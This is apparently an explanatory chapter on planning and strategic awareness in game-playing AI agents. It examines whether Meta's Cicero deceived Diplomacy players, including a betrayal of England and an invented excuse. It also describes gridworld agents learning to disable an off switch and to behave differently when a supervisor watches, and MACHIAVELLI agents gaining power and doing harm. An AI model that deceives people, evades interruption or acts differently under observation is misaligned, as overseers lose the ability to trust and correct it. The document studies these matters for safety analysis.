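Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, exchanges private messages with people in ordinary English and bases its moves partly on what they write. Unlike Pluribus, which estimates its opponents' cards, Cicero also has to persuade other players. It has a richer model of other people than any of the game-playing agents discussed so far, and its critics say it used that model to deceive the people it played with.

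### Why players have to negotiate

Seven players each control a European power at the start of the twentieth century. They compete for provinces called supply centres, and a player who holds a majority of them wins. If nobody does, the game ends by agreement or at a turn limit, and each player's score depends on how many centres they hold.

In Diplomacy, all armies and fleets are equally strong, so a unit can't push another out of a province without support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Each power starts with only three or four units, so a player without help usually makes little progress, and two neighbours who cooperate can overrun a third. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. According to Meta AI, the only way to win is to build trust and cooperate.

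This makes self-play less useful than it is in chess or poker, because an agent may learn habits that its copies share but people don't. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that one self-play method reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly with several human players, even when players couldn't send messages. They therefore designed Cicero to stay close to human play. Their data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of which included messages.

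### One turn, from prediction to message

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It has just suggested that they both stop and turn to other enemies.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A network trained on human games takes in the board and the conversation, and estimates how likely a person would be to give each possible set of orders. These estimates are unreliable on their own, partly because the network can learn accidental links between words and moves. Cicero adjusts them with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want good results but also tend to do what people usually do:

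πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ)

τᵢ(a) is the network's estimate of the probability that player i will choose action a, Qᵢ(a) is how good the action would be for that player, and πᵢ(a) is the adjusted prediction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose the network gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, and an attack would be worth 0.1 more to England than a retreat. The predicted chance of an attack then rises to 22% if λ is 1, and to 40% if λ is 0.1. Because the value of each player's action depends on what the others do, Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

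A promise raises the network's estimate that the player will make the promised move, and a good reason to break the promise lowers the adjusted prediction. Cicero never labels the message itself as true or false. When England accepts the truce in the example, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and it pulls back its own fleet. When England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks too. When England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of two coastal provinces, Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

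When Cicero predicts what a player will do, the only messages it uses are those it has exchanged with that player. If Cicero and Germany have agreed to attack England, Cicero predicts England's moves on the assumption that England doesn't know.

Cicero then chooses its own orders by the highest score:

score(a) = u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

The first term, u(a), is the expected value of action a against the predicted moves of the other players. The second slightly favours actions that fit what Cicero has said in its conversations. If the network gives an agreed move a 90% probability and a betrayal 1%, the second term favours the agreed move by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.014. Cicero will then choose the betrayal if its expected value is more than 0.014 higher.

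The expected values come from a value function that Cicero learned through self-play, with piKL keeping the play human-like. As in AlphaZero, planning produced the training targets. The self-play games contained no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. During a real game, Cicero plans orders only for the current turn and uses the value function to estimate how the rest of the game will go.

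The chosen orders become part of an intent, which also includes the orders Cicero aims to get from the recipient. From the orders it predicts the recipient is reasonably likely to choose, Cicero picks those that benefit it most. A language model with 2.7 billion weights then writes a message to match the intent. It was trained on human messages that another model had labelled with the moves they implied. In 126 test situations, experts judged about 93% of its messages consistent with Cicero's plan.

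Finally, Cicero filters the messages. One filter detects nonsense, and another detects messages that don't match the intent, though this second filter caught only 65% of such messages in a test. A third predicts how the players would respond to each candidate message and removes any that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. This stops Cicero from telling a player that it is about to attack them. Cicero therefore chooses its words partly for their effects, unlike a language model that simply writes a plausible business plan.

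Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the latest version.

### The online league

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

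Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The site tells its users that it has taken part in AI research, but nobody told these players that an AI was in their games. One player mentioned after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

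### Deception or a change of plan

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved this by controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further and said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of the games and disagreed, concluding that Cicero had deceived other players. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, which a system can do without having beliefs or goals of its own. Among their examples, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and said afterwards that it had expected Russia to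 betray it.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Park and O'Gara (2023), in a summary also called *AI Deception*, quote some of the messages. Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to invade. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support England there. When England accepted, Cicero told Germany to move in, adding that "England thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany.

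The order of the messages is weaker evidence than it would be for a person, because Cicero replaces its plan after every message. It may have planned to help Germany, switched to supporting England when it wrote to England, and switched back after England replied. In that case, each message would have matched the plan at the time. Or the promise may never have matched the plan, and the filter missed the error. The promise may also have referred to a later turn. Cicero's planner doesn't choose moves for later turns, so those moves in the intent come from a model that imitates people. Such a promise reflects what a person might do next, and Cicero has no plan to carry it out.

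Cicero could have produced the remark about what England thinks without a scheme, even though it sounds like scheming. The language model receives all of Cicero's conversations, including the promise to England, and learned to write from games in which people betray each other.

No part of Cicero is designed to search for false messages that will fool someone, but the filter that protects its plans also keeps it from warning a player it has decided to betray. The LessWrong post *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who each agree to share a flat and then back out. One had already signed for another flat when agreeing. The other gets a job in a different town a week later, and we would think better of that person for saying so promptly, which Cicero never does when its plans change.

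The most likely explanation of the North Sea exchange is therefore that Cicero's plan changed or a message matched it badly, and that a filter favoured silence about attacks. Cicero's intents when it sent each message would show whether this is right. The result for England was the same either way. The post accepts that Cicero's plan could have changed between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception and judges Cicero by its effects instead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads people to accept, even though its designers tried to make it honest.

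Park and colleagues also cite a reply Cicero gave after it had been down for ten minutes. A player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent contains only game moves, so Cicero's planning did not affect whether this was true. The language model wrote the kind of excuse a person might give.

Meta's team defended Cicero in an online question-and-answer session in December 2022, before Park and colleagues published their examples. One member, writing from the account MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes changes its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Another, Andrew Goff, wrote that it had only "lied" by accident. In 2024, according to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us*, Meta did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived people. The company described Cicero as purely a research project, with models trained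 only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

### How much the messages helped

Cicero might win because it negotiates well or because it chooses good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the three sent Cicero's normal messages, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old human games. Playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres. The best kind of message was worth only 0.2 more than random ones, which was within the margin of error. This is good evidence that messages do little to help Cicero when it plays copies of itself, but people might respond to them differently.

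Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Comparing players who had the same country shows its strength more clearly. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, and people finished with 1.0. For Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

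To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and recorded Cicero's plans from its software. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. A program also looked for broken commitments, meaning moves that a player promised but didn't make.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
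|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero was about half as successful as human players at persuading people. It was also hard to persuade, which fits co-author Jonathan May's comment in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it doesn't react much to what other players write. The truce with England shows that a message can change its plan, but this seems uncommon.

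The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it couldn't detect false offers of a general alliance. It also counted honest changes of plan. Even so, the results don't support the idea that Cicero wins by deceiving people more often than they deceive each other.

The players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Unlike the players in the league, they knew that at least one opponent was a program, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were programs. They also lied to Cicero more often, marking 273 of their roughly 5,100 messages to it as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their roughly 2,300 messages to each other.

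Cicero's success therefore seems to come mostly from its choice of moves. Meta AI's account of the game still holds for people of similar skill, who need allies to get ahead, but a player with much better tactics can evidently win without being especially persuasive. Both the league and this study used short negotiation periods. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer ones to be harder for Cicero, because people then discuss more complicated plans.

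### Does Cicero have strategic awareness?

A Washington Post headline, quoted by Courthouse News, described Diplomacy as a "ruthless, power-seeking game". The description is fair within the game, where more supply centres let a player keep more units, which help to take further centres. Cicero's value function estimates how gaining or losing centres will affect its score. Cicero also predicts what real people will do and how its messages will affect them, which partly satisfies the part of Carlsmith's definition that concerns power over people.

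Cicero represents people only through the orders they might give. It does not model how a message will affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game, so when it evaluates a betrayal, it leaves out the later harm from losing that player's trust. A person trying to gain influence over others would need to consider that harm even within Diplomacy. Cicero's planner also cannot represent anything outside the game, such as money, computers, companies or the life of the person sending the messages.

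Cicero's language model trained on text from the internet before it learned Diplomacy, so it may contain some information about the wider world. But Cicero can't plan with that information, because its planner works only with moves and their values. If the language model offered a player real money for an alliance, and the message passed the checks for off-topic content, Cicero could estimate how the offer would change the player's orders. Its planner would still contain no information about what money is or what else it could buy.

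Cicero therefore meets the planning condition but has only a narrow version of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. 80,000 Hours likewise notes that game-playing systems such as Cicero work only for specific uses.

### Cicero and the four questions

Cicero chooses its orders and rejects some messages based on their predicted consequences, so it meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning. Noam Brown of the Meta team wrote from the MetaAI_Official account that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score. When every option is equally good, as in a hopeless position, it plays as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

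Cicero's planning model covers the map, the rules, the value of positions, and how people tend to play and keep their word. Its predictions depend on both the board and the conversation. The planner looks only one turn ahead before it relies on the value function.

The model includes Cicero as one of the seven powers, the people at the table as players, and what each of them might expect from Cicero after talking with it. It doesn't include Meta's researchers or the computer Cicero runs on. The excuse about a girlfriend shows how little Cicero's answers about itself depend on the facts.

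All of Cicero's plans involve power over provinces, and it tries to influence real people to gain that power. When planning, Cicero takes this influence into account only through the orders people submit, and does not consider what it could do with influence after the game ends.

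## Hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA: agents trained in many game worlds

Cicero and the other game-playing agents can plan only within their games, and one obvious remedy is to train agents in many more worlds. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind have done this on a large scale, and some of their agents do well on tasks they have never seen. Carlsmith could imagine multi-agent reinforcement learning producing systems with both planning and strategic awareness, and these projects partly test that idea.

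In open-ended training, an agent has no final task to master. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes it as preparing an agent for any situation in a domain when its designers know only the range of possible tasks. It usually relies on an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks generated automatically. Self-play produces one because each player's improvement gives the other a harder problem. A program can also produce one by repeatedly picking tasks that the agent can almost do.

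### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders earn 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

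Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

1. **Running and chasing.** At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers followed.
2. **Forts.** After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a shelter.
3. **Ramps.** After another 75 million games, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelter.
4. **Ramp defence.** About 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.
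5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million games in total, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.
6. **Surf defence.** The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too. Other agents exploited errors in the physics, and some hiders left the play area, using boxes as shields. These tricks don't show that the agents knew they were in a simulation, because an agent trained only under these physical laws has no reason to treat box surfing as stranger than walking.

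The sequence also depended on the scale of training and the variety of layouts. Training never succeeded when each update used 16,000 or fewer chunks of experience, compared with the usual 64,000. Fewer strategies appeared when the layout was less random.

Training would teach the hiders to lock the ramps before the seekers can move if games with locked ramps tended to go better for the hiders. The habit looks like planning because it prevents an attack that hasn't begun, but trial and error could be enough to produce it. Agents in AlphaStar's league found new strategies this way.

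Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned by retraining them on five new tasks. They compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents trained only to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, finding the order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents with no earlier training, even though they had built shelters in hide-and-seek. In a test of object permanence, six boxes moved out of sight behind walls, and a classifier was used to predict from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. Agents trained to explore did slightly better on this test than the hide-and-seek agents. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to transfer easily.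 They did not look for plans inside the network in any of the five tests.

### XLand's generated games

Hide-and-seek is still one game. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, introduced XLand, a DeepMind environment that generates the games as well. A task combines three things:

- **A world**, made of floors, walls and ramps, with movable objects in four shapes and three colours. Even on a 9 × 9 grid there are more than 10^16 possible layouts.
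- **A goal for each player**, built from simple relations such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid", which the generator can negate or join with "and" and "or". This gives more than 10^37 two-player games.
- **Other players**, which may do nothing, move at random or be trained agents with goals of their own.

The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met, for up to 900 steps (two minutes).

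Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the system tests each task before using it. The agent tries the task ten times, and so does a player that moves at random. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as illustrations, the system would reject a task if the random player averaged 5 points or more, or if the agent ever scored above 450. It would also require the agent to beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. The thresholds change during training. As the agent improves, tasks that once passed become too easy and harder ones replace them. Removing this filter reduced performance on the hardest tenth of tasks by about 65%.

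The final agent scored at least once in 95% of the test tasks, none of which had appeared in training. A person couldn't have solved the others either. Scoring once is a low standard, since the goal has to hold for only one step. On a selection of hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 39% of the highest conceivable score. After 30 minutes of further training on each task, it averaged 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time averaged about 9%.

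In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation it never encountered in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just disturb its surroundings when nothing else works. Even if it was moving objects at random, it recognized that the slab had landed in a useful position.

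### How quickly AdA adapts

The XLand agent gets one attempt at a task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to improve over several attempts. They added rules to XLand that turn some objects into others. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules, so it has to experiment, and some rules destroy objects it needs.

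An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can use what it has found out. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so everything it learns about a new task is in its memory. During training it had between one and six attempts at each task.

AdA's training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. To choose among them, the system kept an archive of the 1,000 most useful ones it had found, scoring each by the average over the last attempt of:

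|r + γ V(s′) − V(s)|

This is the size of the correction from the noughts-and-crosses example, with a discount γ and rewards along the way. If AdA has mastered a task, it can usually predict its reward, so the error is small. The error is also small if the task is hopeless, because AdA predicts no reward and gets none. Large errors tend to come from tasks in between.

With more attempts, AdA's score rose on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, after each person had practised on 23 others. Median scores rose with more attempts for both AdA and the people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as they did. In one task, the player must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys those objects. AdA tried different combinations in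 its early attempts, then went to the right objects more directly in later ones.

People did better on a few tasks, including one where the player has to use one object to move another, which very rarely comes up in XLand. AdA did better on some tasks that needed precise control, although the people had complained of lag. The comparison measures how fast a practised player picks up a new task. It isn't evidence that AdA learns as efficiently as a person overall, since its 100 billion training steps amount to more than a century of play.

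In theory, agents trained this way can learn to experiment exactly as much as is worthwhile, as AIXI does. AdA approximates this only for tasks built from XLand's objects and rules.

AdA is trained with a model like MuZero's, but the model predicts only four steps ahead, or about half a second, and AdA doesn't use tree search when it acts. If AdA plans a sequence of experiments lasting many seconds, its network must have learned to do that planning in its memory, as the Sokoban agent's did. Bauer and colleagues didn't test whether it had.

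### Training in generated worlds

XLand depends on a simulator that people wrote. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents entirely inside worlds generated by a neural network. They recorded skilled, mediocre and random players in seven games from the Procgen benchmark, which uses a program to generate levels. One network learned from these recordings to produce the next image from the last four images and actions, and another learned to predict rewards and the end of the game.

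The agent then practised on the generated images, which covered only the seven games in the recordings. Half the time it started from a random recorded situation, and half the time from one where earlier outcomes had been better than it predicted. It did significantly better on new levels of the real games than agents trained by the leading earlier methods.

Pantè and colleagues used a video model to analyse recordings of agents in small StarCraft battles and recommend what they should practise next. In one case the agents lost every battle, but the recording showed that they were losing a strong position near the end, which a curriculum based on scores alone could have missed. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%. The video method produced better training sequences than methods that relied on numerical scores.

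### Objects, other players and a clock

Stooke and colleagues sorted the XLand agent's internal activity into clusters and checked which facts they could identify from the clusters, counting a fact as represented if they could identify it with at least 80% accuracy. The network represented whether the agent was holding something, whether the game had just begun, and whether its goal currently held. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it must work out from what it sees whether its goal holds. The network represented only the relations in the goal that mattered for the option the agent was pursuing. Value equivalence would suggest much the same for MuZero.

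The agent can also choose between ways of meeting a goal. Its designers built the network to estimate the reward from each option and to switch to a better one. In one game, the agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead. It chose by predicted results, but comparing two estimates of total reward doesn't require working out the steps in between.

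The agent's knowledge of other players is limited. In one task, it scores when another player, programmed to follow it, stands on a certain floor. The agent only has to walk there, but it never did so without extra training. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to the agent not experimenting with the other player's behaviour. It learned to do this within 30 minutes of practice on that task, which shows that an agent can be trained to influence another player without necessarily gaining a general understanding of influence.

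These environments contain rough equivalents of being switched off. In XLand, a player can "tag" another, which removes the tagged player from the world for three seconds. AdA's input includes the time left in the current attempt and information about how many attempts remain. These events are observable, vary and affect reward, so training would push a model like MuZero's to represent them. AdA can therefore learn that its time is running out, but it can't change the time limit or learn from its observations who set it.

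### An off switch in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment with an off switch. The agent moves around a small grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 for every step. The direct route crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the game ends at step 100. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption.

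According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12. The average rewards are therefore:

Direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

Detour: 50 − 12 = 38

Pressing the button increases the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of interruption is above about 3%. The designers want the agent to ignore interruptions, so they judge it by a separate score that counts only games without an interruption. On that score, the direct route gets 42 and pressing the button gets 38.

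A very simple learner can discover the button. Suppose an agent presses it by chance in one game out of ten and otherwise takes the direct route. Its average score is about −22, so a game in which it presses the button goes about 60 points better than expected. A rule like the one that trained the Sokoban agent then makes the moves leading to the button more likely. The agent doesn't need to know what an interruption is. In a version of the task from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), it observes only a single whole number that encodes its position and whether the button is down.

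Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, on this and other tasks where the reward leaves out something the designers care about. Both learned to collect reward quite well but did poorly on the designers' hidden scores. The researchers expected this because neither program had a mechanism for handling incomplete rewards.

Two agents with the same information about an off switch could differ in whether they resist it, because they use different learning rules. Leike and colleagues describe a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong for interruptions that override the agent's actions instead of freezing it. A Q-learning agent values an action on the assumption that it will choose the best actions afterwards, so it becomes indifferent to such interruptions. Agents that learn from what actually happens next, including the imposed actions, can learn to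 avoid being interrupted.

Changing the grid, like reversing the rules of noughts and crosses, would show whether an agent is planning or acting from habit. If the button started causing interruptions instead of preventing them, only an agent that planned with an updated model would immediately stop pressing it.

Another task in the set has a supervisor, who is present in half of the games. A shortcut is punished only when the supervisor is present, which the agent can see. The agent can learn to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor is present and take it otherwise, although it treats the supervisor only as a signal that predicts punishment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* with agents built on language models, which have learned about switches and supervisors from text.

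### Power in text adventures

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark covers far more of human life. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, built it from 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes. The player reads a scene, chooses a listed action, and earns points for achievements in the story. Language models labelled the scenes for harm to others, ethical violations such as lying and stealing, and gains in power, including money and social influence.

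The researchers trained a model-free agent that estimates how much reward each listed action will bring. It earned more points than an agent that picked actions at random, but it also gained more power and did more harm. Adding a penalty for harmful actions made its behaviour more ethical, though there was some tension between behaving ethically and scoring highly.

The power scores describe what happens in the story, and the agent never sees them. If taking a bribe early in a story often leads to an achievement several scenes later, the value of taking the bribe rises in the same way as the value of a good square in noughts and crosses, whether or not the agent represents what money can buy. The game writers also decided what to reward, and in many stories an ambitious character gets further. The results show that reward and power often go together in such stories, so training for one tends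 to bring the other. An agent that understood power would also seek it in an unfamiliar story where power was useful for a new reason, and avoid it where it was useless.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to strategic awareness. The agent in the grid can learn to disable its off switch without any broad model of the world, and an agent that has such a model might leave the switch alone because the button isn't worth the detour.

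### More tasks or a broader subject

More varied tasks don't necessarily cover a broader range of subjects. AdA's version of XLand allows at least 10^40 tasks, but they are all built from four shapes, three colours and four relations (touching, being near, holding and seeing), so none can include a computer, a salary or an engineer who can end the experiment. Hide-and-seek and XLand greatly increased variety and added some physical subject matter, such as tools, obstacles and hidden objects. The off-switch task introduced a new subject, interruption, with almost no variety. MACHIAVELLI increased both variety and the range of subjects, though its subject matter is fiction.

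Variety in training helps agents generalize. When Bauer and colleagues enlarged AdA's pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, scores on new tasks rose, especially for larger networks. Variety also encourages agents to experiment, which would help them learn about a broader world if they ever entered one. But agents still have trouble with familiar kinds of objects when those objects can do things that never came up in training. For example, the XLand agent walks into a chasm it can't escape, because its training worlds never contained a trap.

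Worlds generated from internet video could cover more subjects, since such video shows people, machines and offices. But training would do little to make an agent like MuZero represent them unless they affected its reward. Plans for much larger training environments therefore depend on what the environments contain as well as their size.

### The many-world agents and the four questions

Nobody has tested the hide-and-seek agents or AdA as Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban agent, so it is unknown whether these agents choose actions by predicting their consequences. The XLand agent compares the predicted rewards of different ways to meet its goal, which is at least a weak form of planning. The simple learners in the off-switch task and MACHIAVELLI need only an estimate or a habit to behave as they do.

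The hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA agents represent objects, spaces, simple tools and the behaviour of other players. AdA can also learn new rules within minutes if they resemble those it was trained on. The MACHIAVELLI agent's input describes a much wider range of things, but the published scores don't show how many of them the agent represents.

Each agent observes its own body or position, and AdA also observes how much time it has left. None of them observes the computer it runs on or the researchers. The gridworld's off switch and supervisor represent real ones, but the agent could treat them like any other square or signal.

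Several of these agents gain power within their worlds. The hiders lock the ramps so that the seekers can't use them, the learner in the grid can disable its interruption, and the MACHIAVELLI agent gains money and influence. In each case, training can produce the behaviour by rewarding its results, even if the agent has no model of why power is useful.

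## The superlearner proposal: superintelligence from experience alone

The hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA agents learned in worlds written by people, which contained no computers, salaries or engineers. David Silver, who developed AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want agents to learn from the real world instead. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own interactions with the world. Such agents would encounter the things that strategic awareness is about, such as computers and engineers.

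### From simulations to the real world

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games such as Go, poker and StarCraft II, but its agents never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones. In the era of human data, language models gained breadth by imitating people but lost the ability to discover things for themselves, which AlphaZero had. Silver and Sutton think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, and that useful human data is running out. An agent that learns from experience generates its own data, which improves as the agent does.

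Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to achieve a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a formal system checked every proof, which makes AlphaProof's task more like a board game than most real-world work.

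Silver and Sutton propose agents with one continuous stream of experience, lasting months or years, so that they could accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The agents would act through computer interfaces, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as exam marks, profits or carbon dioxide levels, rather than from an expert's opinion of whether an action looks good.

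They would also plan with a world model, another name for an environment model. In one example, a health assistant considers recommending a gym or a podcast. Its model predicts how each recommendation would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. This is much like MuZero's approach, except that the model predicts how a person will respond.

A user needs some way to tell such an agent what to do. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns the user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent would learn from these measured signals, and a small amount of feedback on the user's satisfaction would adjust which signals the network uses.

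### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It aims to build general superintelligence in the form of AI "superlearners" by concentrating on reinforcement learning, according to the profile *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*.

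The superlearner proposal is more radical than the one in the 2025 paper, which lets agents use language models when they plan. Writing for the investment firm Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as a system with no pre-training that learns everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. Index Ventures, another investor, says in its announcement, *The Superlearner*, that a successful version would rediscover even language.

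AlphaZero supports this plan, since it surpassed every human player without seeing a human game. But the version of AlphaStar trained without human data played StarCraft very badly. The real world is more like StarCraft than chess, because results come late and random actions rarely add up to a good strategy.

Sutton left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab wants to build an agent that never stops learning and needs only about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The 2025 paper said existing technology was a strong enough foundation, but according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton has since called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas.

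Sutton outlines a design in the abstract of a talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The agent plans with an explicit world model. All of its parts keep learning, and each weight has its own step size (the α in the noughts-and-crosses example), which the agent also learns. It keeps inventing new concepts and setting itself subtasks based on them.

In the Sequoia podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed explain why they think learning must never stop. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's model of the world will therefore be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

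For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake", because a program that generates it can only describe a small world. Javed sees some value in simulators but wants agents to build their own, since they can correct a model they learned themselves. Ineffable seems to have a different view, since by Huang and Lin's account its superlearner would learn in a world built to teach it. What it learned about people and power would then depend on what its designers put in that world, as it did for AdA.

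The founders' evidence comes mostly from narrower systems and individual methods. Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. Curing it would remove one obstacle to lifelong learning, but neither continual backprop nor AlphaProof shows that an agent can gain broad knowledge of the world from experience alone.

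Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, and people could correct a bad reward step by step. Real-world experiments also take time, which may slow AI self-improvement.

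Sutton has been more dismissive of the risks elsewhere. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech he gave in Shanghai that year, in which he said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy.

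### What a general agent has to know

The strongest argument that broadly capable agents learn about the world is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design and training.

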